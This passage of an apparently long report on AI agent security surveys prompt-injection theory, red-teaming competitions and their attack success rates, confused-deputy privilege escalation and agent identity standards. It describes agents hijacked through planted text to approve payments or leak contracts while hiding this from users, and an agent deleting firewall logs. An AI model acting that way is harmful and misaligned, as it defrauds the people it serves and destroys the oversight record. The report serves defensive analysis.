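where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two sources never produce the same internal numbers and 0 if they produce them equally often. With a distance of 0.98, for instance, even the best judge is wrong 1% of the time. Next, they show that untrusted text feeds into the computation that selects the model's next action, as it must if the model is to read an email at all. Finally, anyone can write the same message in a practically unlimited number of ways, by translating it or changing its characters, and training can cover only some of them.

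The last step shows that training can't guarantee safe behaviour on every version of a message. It does not show that any particular model will fail on one, although the proof equates the two. The property in the proof is that a model's decisions depend on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. This differs from resistance to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every planted command, however encoded, would have the property. The result is a good reason not to rely on training alone, but weaker evidence that prompt injection will always work.

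Pant and colleagues also exempt some designs from the theorem, including those that process trusted and untrusted text separately and those that run checks in software outside the model. They name ASIDE as an early example of separate processing. Attacks on ASIDE still succeeded fairly often, so a design that the theorem doesn't cover isn't necessarily safe.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) is about wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. It proves that no wrapper can simultaneously treat similar prompts similarly, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every output safe. Roughly, this is because safe prompts shade into unsafe ones, so a wrapper that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave some prompt exactly on the border unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover systems that can reject a prompt, as many real filters do.

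Neither result settles whether a complete fix is possible. Schneier and Raghavan's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) calls prompt injection unsolvable, but its confident claim is about today's models. It also says that nobody knows whether a model could be immune while commands and untrusted inputs share a channel. The evidence therefore fits the NCSC's view that a complete fix "may never" be found better than the claim that one never will be.

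### People fall for tricks too

An employer might tolerate this risk, since companies let employees handle money even though fraudsters regularly fool them. OpenAI takes roughly this view. It wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. Its later advice compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so its software caps the refunds.

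This is a good reply to anyone who would ban agents because they are imperfect, but a weak one to the NCSC, which also recommends limiting the damage. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that outsiders may always be able to trick into using its powers for them. He wants ordinary code to constrain what it can do.

The comparison also makes the agent look safer than it is. Schneier and Raghavan imagine a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. Almost any worker would refuse, because workers know what normally happens in their job and stop to ask when something feels wrong. Workers can still be fooled. In one series of frauds, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. But a story that fools one manager may fail with the next.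 With agents, thousands of companies may run copies of the same model, so an attacker can practise on one copy before trying the others. OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will eventually resist social engineering better than a person does. If that happens, the model could be given looser limits, but it would still need some, as people do.

The employee comparison does help with the NCSC's last recommendation, to drop uses where the remaining risk is too high. How much risk is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. In the CV example, a successful injection might get an unqualified candidate an interview, where the interviewer would probably notice. Human screeners also make mistakes, so an employer could reasonably accept this risk if the tool only recommends whom to interview. The tool would be much harder to justify if it could send job offers, or access other candidates'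 files and email them out.

### When the user wants the document's instructions followed

The CV is an easy case in one respect, because a recruiter never wants the agent to follow instructions in one. Suppose a member of staff asks the procurement agent to register the company with a new vendor by following the vendor's guide. The steps include creating an account, uploading a tax form and emailing a certificate to a given address. An outsider wrote these instructions, and the user wants the agent to follow them. But the guide also includes a step for sending the company's contracts with its other suppliers, which the user would not want to send.

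If the software marks the whole guide as data and the model never acts on data, the agent can't do the job, but marking the guide as instructions gives the vendor the user's authority. ASIDE does not resolve this, because it assumes each text's role is fixed in advance.

The instruction hierarchy allows a middle course. Under the formal rule that Guo and colleagues use, the model starts with all possible responses and works down the ranking from the system to the tools, keeping only those that satisfy each source's instructions. If no responses would remain, it ignores the conflicting instructions. The agent could then follow the guide wherever it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked source. But the user never mentioned contracts, so the request for them may not conflict with anything either. Read literally, the rule would require the agent to send them unless a higher-ranked source had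 explicitly forbidden it.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which outside content can offer guidance on the task but can't by itself authorise a departure from what the user asked. *AlignSentinel* (2026) similarly separates instructions that fit the user's task from those that redirect the model. Either test would let the agent upload the tax form and refuse to send the contracts. But somebody still has to decide what belongs to the task, and if the model decides, it will already have read the vendor's explanation of why the contracts are necessary.

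*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) explains why the wording of an instruction can't settle whether an agent should follow it. The paper draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which whether a flow of information is proper depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it moves. Sending a tax form to a vendor's accounts department during registration is normal, but sending the same form to a stranger is a leak, even if the two requests are identical word for word.

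The comparison with SQL fails here, and better models would not change that. A vendor search never needs to run a command typed into the name field, so the database can reject all of them. But the user attached the guide for the agent to follow its instructions. Even a model that always knew which words came from the vendor would have to work out which of the vendor's steps the user would accept. The user could list in the request which documents the agent may send and to whom, and ordinary code could enforce the list. But the user would have to read the guide first, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

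## How often prompt injection succeeds

Researchers usually measure prompt injection by its attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The rate depends on the model, what the attackers know, how many tries they get and what the testers count as success. Published rates for well-known models since January 2025 range from 0% to over 90%, and much of the variation comes from differences between the tests.

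### The US hijacking tests of January 2025

In January 2025, NIST described tests of an agent built on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the tests in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, workplace chat and banking environments from ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across data containing a planted instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

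The strongest attack already in AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, although the team had not designed them for those.

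The model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor had, so a tester who used only those attacks would have been falsely reassured. This is the argument for adaptive testing, in which the attacker adjusts to the system under test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with defences. Attacks adapted to a defence often got past it even when fixed attacks never had.

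In CAISI's tests, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five of the attacker's tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files. Elaborate data theft succeeded much less often, but it would do far more damage than a stray email. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was both easy and dangerous. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time.

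### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran a public competition with UK AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Participants tried to make agents carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour without knowing which of 22 models they were attacking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts and more than 60,000 successes, a little over 3%. Success rates for individual models ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%, according to Gray Swan.

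Zou and colleagues then used the data to build a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. Its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time across all the agents they tested. The gap between 3% and 100% shows the effect of selection, since most attempts in a competition fail, but someone who keeps the successful ones has a much more dangerous collection. They also found that a model's size, its general capability and the computing power it used while answering had almost no bearing on how well it resisted attacks.

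### The competition published in March 2026

In the 2025 competition, an attack could count even if the agent's reply revealed it, but Gray Swan's next large competition was stricter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. The competition ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. UK AISI, CAISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all involved in the project.

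The agent used tools for work such as finance, healthcare or online shopping in 18 scenarios, worked on software in 15, and operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard in eight. Each scenario had a harmless user request, one place where an attacker could plausibly put text, and a harmful action the attacker wanted the agent to take. The organisers chose harmful actions close to the agent's current job. For the procurement agent, the equivalent would be approving a wrong invoice while processing invoices, which is harder to spot than a sudden attempt to delete a database.

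Participants also had to keep the attack hidden from the user. Most users read only an agent's final reply, so they are likely to catch a fraudulent payment if the reply mentions it, but may accept the result if the reply describes only routine work. The agent's record of tool calls would often reveal the attack, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complex for people to check effectively, a problem that also affects human approval.

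Up to two judges decided whether an attack had succeeded. One was ordinary code that compared the agent's tool calls with the harmful action. The other was a language model, which was given the conversation without the attacker's text and scored the agent's final turn from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment. Each score had to be above 7 for the attack to pass this judge. The organisers based that threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, two used only the language model and seven used only the code. In those seven, an attack could apparently count even if the agent's reply revealed it.

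### Results by model

Participants successfully attacked every model at least once. Dziemian and colleagues found that attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final figures cover 37 scenarios, after the organisers excluded four from a trial round. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37, while Opus 4.5 failed in 13 after about 12,000 attempts.

General capability was a poor predictor of these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think the way a developer trains its models matters more than how capable they are. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent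 Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that organisations could use this kind of comparison when choosing a model.

The comparison between models is reasonably fair because participants saw the models under random names and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. Success rates also varied by type of work. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents using tools, 3.13% against those operating a screen and 2.51% against those writing software. The software scenarios used records of real coding sessions, which may have resembled the material in the models' safety training.

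The headline rates leave out many harmful actions because the agent's reply did not hide them well enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also passed the judge in about 53% of those, which gives the headline rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, about 24% of the harmful actions passed both judges, so the action happened in roughly 2% of attempts. An attacker who wants an irreversible bank transfer may not care whether the user reads about it a minute later, so the higher figures are the relevant ones for that attacker.

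### Why the rates are an upper bound, and in what sense

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world. A turn is one response to the user, which may include several tool calls. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could see which tools the agent had already used. A fraudster who emails a company's vendor inbox would normally have to find all this out first. The organisers also asked for the filters that some developers place around their models to be switched off.

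These are good reasons to expect lower rates in practice, but some attackers could still succeed more than 0.5% of the time. That figure is an average over people with very different skills, and a small number of participants achieved a disproportionate share of the successes. The competition also excluded multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can react to what the agent does. A skilled attacker who has studied one company could do better than the average participant, even with less information. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as a measure of a model's security in use.

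Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, argues that a 0.5% success rate is still serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. However, the rate applies only to inputs written as attacks, and most email is not an attack. If the procurement agent read 1,000 emails a day and one in 10,000 was a competent injection, it would receive an attack about every ten days. At 0.5%, one would succeed about every five and a half years. The risk would be much higher than this average on a day when a criminal group targeted the company and sent 100 attacks in an afternoon.

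### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 39% after 100 attempts and 92% after 500. Sending 500 emails costs almost nothing, so a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

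The formula is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another Gray Swan test, which used attacks it rated as very strong. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from the first result.

| Attempts | Measured success against Opus 4.5 | Prediction if attempts were independent |
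|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The success rate levels off over repeated attempts because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If attacks always worked in half of the scenarios and never in the rest, the rate would be 50% after one attempt and still 50% after a thousand. The CAISI tests show a milder version of this. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate was 80%. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have passed 99% after about 24 attempts.

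Attackers can improve their odds by learning which attacks work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, about half or more worked again. A new attempt against Opus 4.5 had a 0.5% chance of success, but an attacker who had already found a working attack could expect far better odds the next time. The formula doesn't account for this learning. During the competition, total successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. For several models, successes rose faster for a while, possibly because someone had found an effective approach and reused it.

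An attack that works on one model can also work on another. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. Those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, with success rates between 44% and 81%. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. For example, none of those sampled from Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, succeeded against Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Switching to another model after an attack may therefore help little unless the new model is much more robust. Having several models check each other also gives less protection than it appears to if one text can fool them all.

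### Figures for current models

Developers have released several generations of models since then. Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter, but its *Latest News* lists no other round between the March results and an unrelated article in August 2026. The newer figures come mainly from security companies and from system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities and safety.

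On Gray Swan's benchmark, prompt injection has succeeded less often against newer Claude models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate after 15 attempts of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent recorded no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes that model as the company's most robust yet on Gray Swan's benchmark.

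OpenAI's figures show less change. TechRepublic reports that average success rates for indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models ranged from 2.94% for Luna to 3.77% for Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that 2.87% of indirect attacks and 0.01% of direct ones succeeded against GPT-6 Sol, based on results OpenAI released in October. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, another model in the new series, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol".

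Outside testers have also compared recent models from many developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, puts attacks into long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks follow patterns that PromptArmor's researchers have found in real systems, and their aims include stealing data and locking files for ransom. The share of attacks that succeeded across the 22 models ranged from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5.

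| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Long office tasks | 10.0% | PromptArmor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Long office tasks | 10.0% | PromptArmor |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
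| GPT-5.6 Sol | Long office tasks | 33.3% | PromptArmor |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Astra | Long office tasks | 7.6% | PromptArmor |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Long office tasks | 4.3% | PromptArmor |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Long office tasks | 2.4% | PromptArmor |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the test. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about nine times as often in PromptArmor's test as in OpenAI's, and success rates against Opus 5 range from 0% to 10%. Gray Swan's tests gave three figures for Opus 4.5: 0.5% for all attacks that participants tried, 2.5% for a set of attacks that had already broken at least one model, and 4.7% for attacks that Gray Swan rated very strong.

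The choice of attacks explains much of this. PromptArmor advertises that its benchmark has the highest success rates against leading models, so it has a commercial reason to look for attacks that work. A developer has the opposite incentive when it reports on its own product. Developers can also train on some of the attacks, because Gray Swan gives each participating company the data on that company's models and on open-weight ones. It withholds the rest to keep the benchmark useful. A better score on Gray Swan's test could therefore partly reflect training on similar attacks. That is still an improvement, but it may not extend to new kinds of attack.

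Success rates also vary with the setting and the safeguards. VentureBeat reports that, in a coding setting, an attacker program that adapts to its target succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts, and in 2.09% with safeguards around the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one restricted coding environment but often failed in the graphical one. Averaging those two results would not show how the model performs in either environment. A purchasing department needs the figure for the setting in which its agent will work, with the safeguards it will have.

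Step-by-step reasoning before an answer may also affect how often attacks succeed. Most models in the 2026 competition ran with reasoning off so that models without it would not be at a disadvantage, but companies often run agents with it on. In the later reruns, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. This is some evidence that reasoning helps, but it comes from only one model.

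Small differences within a test may also be due to chance. PromptArmor gives a margin of ±2.2 percentage points for Gemini 4 Carbon and ±3.8 for GPT-6 Astra, so their ranges overlap. The fall from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra is much too large to be chance. It also agrees with OpenAI's own description of Astra, which makes it some of the better evidence that newer models have improved. The same table does not show that Gemini 4 Carbon is safe enough to run a payment system, since PromptArmor did not test that system or adapt its attacks to it.

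### Evidence from use

Tests on working products are closer to real conditions. In a public challenge from June 2026 that Willison discusses, people made 6,000 attempts to trick one AI assistant, and all failed. If the attempts had been independent and similar to those of real attackers, the success rate would probably be below 0.05%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success 95% of the time. But many participants in such a challenge try similar things, and the most capable attackers may not take part. Willison accepts that developers' training of their models has made these attacks much harder, but advises against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

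EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that a widely used office assistant could be vulnerable outside a staged contest. Cross recounts that indirect prompt injection could extract data from the assistant without the user doing anything, so warning staff about suspicious links would not have helped. The possible loss was large because Copilot, much like the procurement agent, works with an organisation's email and documents. The flaw alone does not establish that criminals used it or how many attempts would have failed.

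Data on real incidents are harder to interpret than the competition results. The vulnerability records behind OWASP's 2026 list contain few prompt injections, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because failed attacks, such as a malicious email that an agent ignores, aren't reported. Cross cites an IBM estimate that the average breach from prompt injection costs $5.89 million. The estimate covers only breaches that were discovered and traced to prompt injection, so an organisation can't use it to work out how likely it is to suffer one.

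An organisation can have red-teamers attack its agent, running with its real tools and safeguards, and measure how often they succeed. It is much harder to estimate how many competent attackers will write to the vendor inbox. Past mail is a weak guide because the number could rise quickly once somebody finds an attack that works and shares it.

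## Privilege escalation and the confused deputy

A hijacked agent can do only what its access allows, so that access largely determines how much damage a successful prompt injection can do. Privilege escalation means gaining the power to do something one is not authorized to do. With agents, people apply the term to several problems that need different remedies.

### Four problems with an agent's access

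An agent can have too much access because somebody granted it more than its job needs. It can also gain access nobody granted, for example by using a password it finds in an old file. An attacker can use the agent's access by getting the agent to act on the attacker's behalf, or can impersonate the agent by stealing its credentials, the keys and tokens that prove its identity to other software.

| Problem | Example with the procurement agent | What the logs show |
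|---|---|---|
| Too much access | It can approve payments, although its job is only to prepare them | Nothing unusual |
| Access nobody granted | It finds a finance manager's password in a shared folder and logs in | The manager approving payments |
| Borrowed access | A fraudster's email gets it to change a vendor's bank details | The agent changing the details, which is true |
| Impersonation | A thief copies its token and approves payments from another computer | The agent approving payments, which is false |

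The joint guidance does not clearly distinguish excessive grants from access that nobody granted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies define "privilege compromise" as an agent gaining more access than its function needs, and they list misconfigured permissions among the causes. An organisation can find excessive grants by reviewing the agent's permissions, but that review won't reveal a forgotten password in a shared folder. NIST warns in an August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*, that agents may find such "orphaned credentials" or exploit flaws even when their own authorisation is strictly limited. The Australian gym agent similarly used a flaw in the booking system to cancel a stranger's reservation.

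### Hardy's compiler

The standard example of borrowed access comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the computer can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would save debugging information.

The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language. It saved these in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging information. The operating system checked that the compiler could write to SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

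Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse all file names in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to add each new one to the list of refused names.

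The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources. It needed Tymshare's authority to save statistics and the user's authority to save debugging output, and it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two. Some programs soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files.

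Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each user would give the compiler another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability to give, and so could not make the compiler write to that file by typing its name.

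### Why an agent fits the pattern

A procurement agent holds authority from the organisation and takes requests from people and programs that have less. A vendor who can't approve a payment can still write to an agent that can. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content causes the agent to misuse the human user's authority. In their view, the agent needs both a valid credential and the right person's authorisation for the particular action.

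The confused deputy problem is harder to prevent in an agent than in the compiler. The compiler used separate code to write statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could have attached the correct authority to each. An agent's model processes the organisation's instructions and the vendor's email together before choosing an action, and no line of code identifies which of the two the action serves.

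Capabilities would still limit the damage. A clerk who wants one invoice checked could give the agent a capability for that invoice alone, so an instruction hidden in the invoice could not get the agent to make a payment. But if the agent held capabilities to pay two vendors, a persuasive email could lead the model to pay the wrong vendor.

### How the procurement attack works

The joint guidance illustrates the confused deputy with its procurement scenario. Once an attacker controls the supposedly low-risk tool, they use crafted requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record only the actions of a trusted agent.

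The organisation seems to have rated the tool by what the tool could do on its own, and a tool that only looks up postcodes is harmless by that measure. But if an agent with payment authority acts on the tool's output, an attacker who controls the tool may be able to influence payments. The tool therefore needs as much scrutiny as the most powerful agent that reads its output.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that the attacker "inherits" the agent's privileges, which could happen in two ways. If the attacker sends requests and the agent carries them out, the agent is a confused deputy. If the agent passes its token to the tool, the attacker can copy the token and impersonate the agent. The crafted requests in the scenario suggest a confused deputy, but a real investigation would have to check for both. Cancelling the token would lock out an impersonator, but a confused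 deputy would carry out the attacker's requests again as soon as it had a new token.

The logs in this scenario accurately show that the agent approved the payments, but they don't record what prompted it to do so. If each entry also named the source of the request, an investigator could see that a lookup tool had started sending payment requests.

### Whose permission should be checked?

In the update-agent scenario, an insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a routine patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs anyway because it has broad write access to the file system.

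The agencies classify this as a behaviour risk, but it also fits their description of a confused deputy, in which a user with few privileges gets a more powerful agent to do what they could not do directly. No prompt injection is involved, because the insider openly asks for the deletion.

The system checked only the agent's permission, and the agent was allowed to delete the logs. Checking the insider's permission as well would have stopped the deletion. But it might also have stopped the patch, because ordinary staff often can't install software themselves. Letting them request installations may be one reason to have an update agent.

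The organisation therefore needs to check what each person may ask the agent to do, which can differ from what that person may do directly. For example, any employee might be allowed to request a patch, but only certain administrators might be allowed to request the deletion of logs. The check has to take the person's identity from the login system, since anyone can claim in a message to work in IT.

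This would not stop a malicious administrator who is allowed to make the request. For that case, the agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. An update agent may well need to change files on every device, but it doesn't need to delete the logs of its actions to install patches.

### Identities, credentials and repeated checks

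Checks like these work only if the system knows which agent is acting, but many people give an agent their own password or run it under their own account. NIST objects that this lets the agent impersonate the user and that nobody can tell afterwards which of them acted. The joint guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and keeping a register of approved agents. Other systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't on the register. An organisation can then shut off one agent without locking out its user or any other agent. This is harder for consumer services, because a shop often can't tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password.

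A separate identity is little help if somebody steals the credentials that prove it. Many agents carry API keys, which are codes that give access to a service, or bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. People often leave these unprotected in configuration files and logs. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, so that a thief can't use them afterwards. NIST observes that organisations commonly run short-lived agents but don't always realise that the credentials should be just as short-lived.

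An attacker who steals a short-lived token can still use it until it expires. The Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession protocol can prevent this by tying the token to a secret key, so that a copy of the token alone is useless. On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

Permissions can also go out of date while an agent is running. The attacker in the customer support scenario exploited permission decisions made at start-up, so the agencies want a central service to decide whether to allow each request when it is made. If the organisation suspended a vendor at noon, the procurement agent's next payment to that vendor would fail, even if the agent had begun the task at eleven.

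Surapani and colleagues also want the decision made at each tool call, and trace the idea to complete mediation, the old security principle that a system should check every attempt at access. How much this helps depends on what the system checks. If it checks only whether the procurement agent may approve payments, it will let every fraudulent payment through. It would also have to check the vendor, the amount and who requested the payment.

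### Delegation that can only shrink

Agents often hand work to other agents, and each handover is a chance for authority to grow. A weak agent could ask a strong one for something that the weak agent may not do, which would make the strong one a confused deputy. The remedy is to let authority shrink or stay the same at each step, but never increase. As a rule, the authority of a chain is the intersection of its members' authorities:

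A(chain) = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Here A₁ is the set of things the first member may do, and the chain may do only what appears in every member's set. If members have different spending limits, the lowest one applies.

Suppose the procurement agent passes an invoice to a checking agent, which passes it to a payment agent. The payment agent serves the whole finance department, so it has a high payment limit.

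| | Read invoices | Read contracts | Approve payments | Email vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent | Yes | Yes | Up to €5,000 | Yes |
| Checking agent | Yes | Yes | Up to €1,000 | No |
| Payment agent | Yes | No | Up to €20,000 | No |
| The chain | Yes | No | Up to €1,000 | No |

If the payment agent applied only its own limit, an attacker who controlled the checking agent could get a €15,000 payment approved. Under the rule, the attacker can get at most €1,000 per payment. The person who starts the task also counts as a member of the chain, so a request from a clerk with a €500 limit would cap the whole chain at €500.

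To apply the rule, the payment agent has to know who is in the chain. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to pass this information from one agent to the next and reduce the authority at each step. The joint guidance would also forbid agents to change their own privileges. It would let them delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

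Taken literally, the rule would have stopped Hardy's compiler from writing to the statistics file, because users had no right to write to it and so a chain of user and compiler would have had none either. The rule makes sense for actions that a program takes on somebody's behalf, but the program needs separate authority for its own bookkeeping. The rule would also stop the update agent from installing a patch for an employee unless the employee's set of permissions included the right to request one through the agent.

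The rule also misses prompt injection. If a vendor's email hijacks the agent, the vendor's lack of authority doesn't reduce the chain's, because nobody delegated anything to the vendor and it is therefore not in the chain. If a finance manager asked the agent to process the inbox, the hijacked agent could use every permission that the manager and the agent share. Surapani and colleagues therefore track where information came from separately from who delegated authority, and propose basing each decision on both. Some designs do this by cutting an agent's privileges once it has read untrusted text.

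### The US concept paper and its successor

The US government has started work on standards for agent identity but has not yet issued detailed guidance. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The project would produce a practice guide with examples built from commercial products in NIST's laboratories.

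The standards under consideration are already widely used in other software. They include OAuth, which lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing the password, and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. Booth and colleagues also propose tracking where an agent's prompts and input data came from, which could supply the information missing from the procurement agent's logs.

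They limit the project to agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The project would therefore cover the procurement agent, but not a vendor's agent that writes to it. Much of the paper consists of questions to the public. One is how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Another concerns agents that combine data from several sources into an answer the user may not be entitled to see. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems.

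The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST concluded from them in an August blog post that early users of agents were repeating old mistakes, such as shared passwords and overly broad access. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. The project continues as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, with "SI" in place of "AI". The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and is still accepting more, with no fixed deadline.

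### The Vercel and Context AI breach

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed a breach that began with one employee's use of an AI office suite made by Context AI. The suite let agents create documents and act in a user's other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer of Context AI, but Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant this access to the company's Google Workspace, which holds a firm's email and documents.

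In March, Context AI found an intruder in its cloud systems. It learned only in April that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, and from there got into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker could then read settings that customers had stored with Vercel but had not marked as sensitive, a mark that protects settings from being read. Vercel told customers to replace any passwords and keys in those settings. It notified a limited group of customers at first and a small number more later, and closed the incident on 16 October.

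Each company emphasises the other's part. Vercel traces the breach to the compromise at Context AI, and its bulletin doesn't mention the "Allow All" grant or Vercel's own OAuth settings, both of which Context AI mentions. The accounts are compatible, and the attack probably needed both the stolen token and the broad grant.

The attacker stole a token that existed so that agents could act for the employee, and used it directly, so this was a case of excessive access and impersonation. Neither company describes any prompt injection or misbehaving agent, and a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference. A narrower grant could have kept the attacker out of most of the employee's account, and requiring administrators to approve outside applications might have prevented the grant altogether. It is less clear whether short-lived tokens would have helped, because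 neither company states how long the stolen one was valid or how soon the attacker used it.

### Whether narrow permissions defeat the purpose

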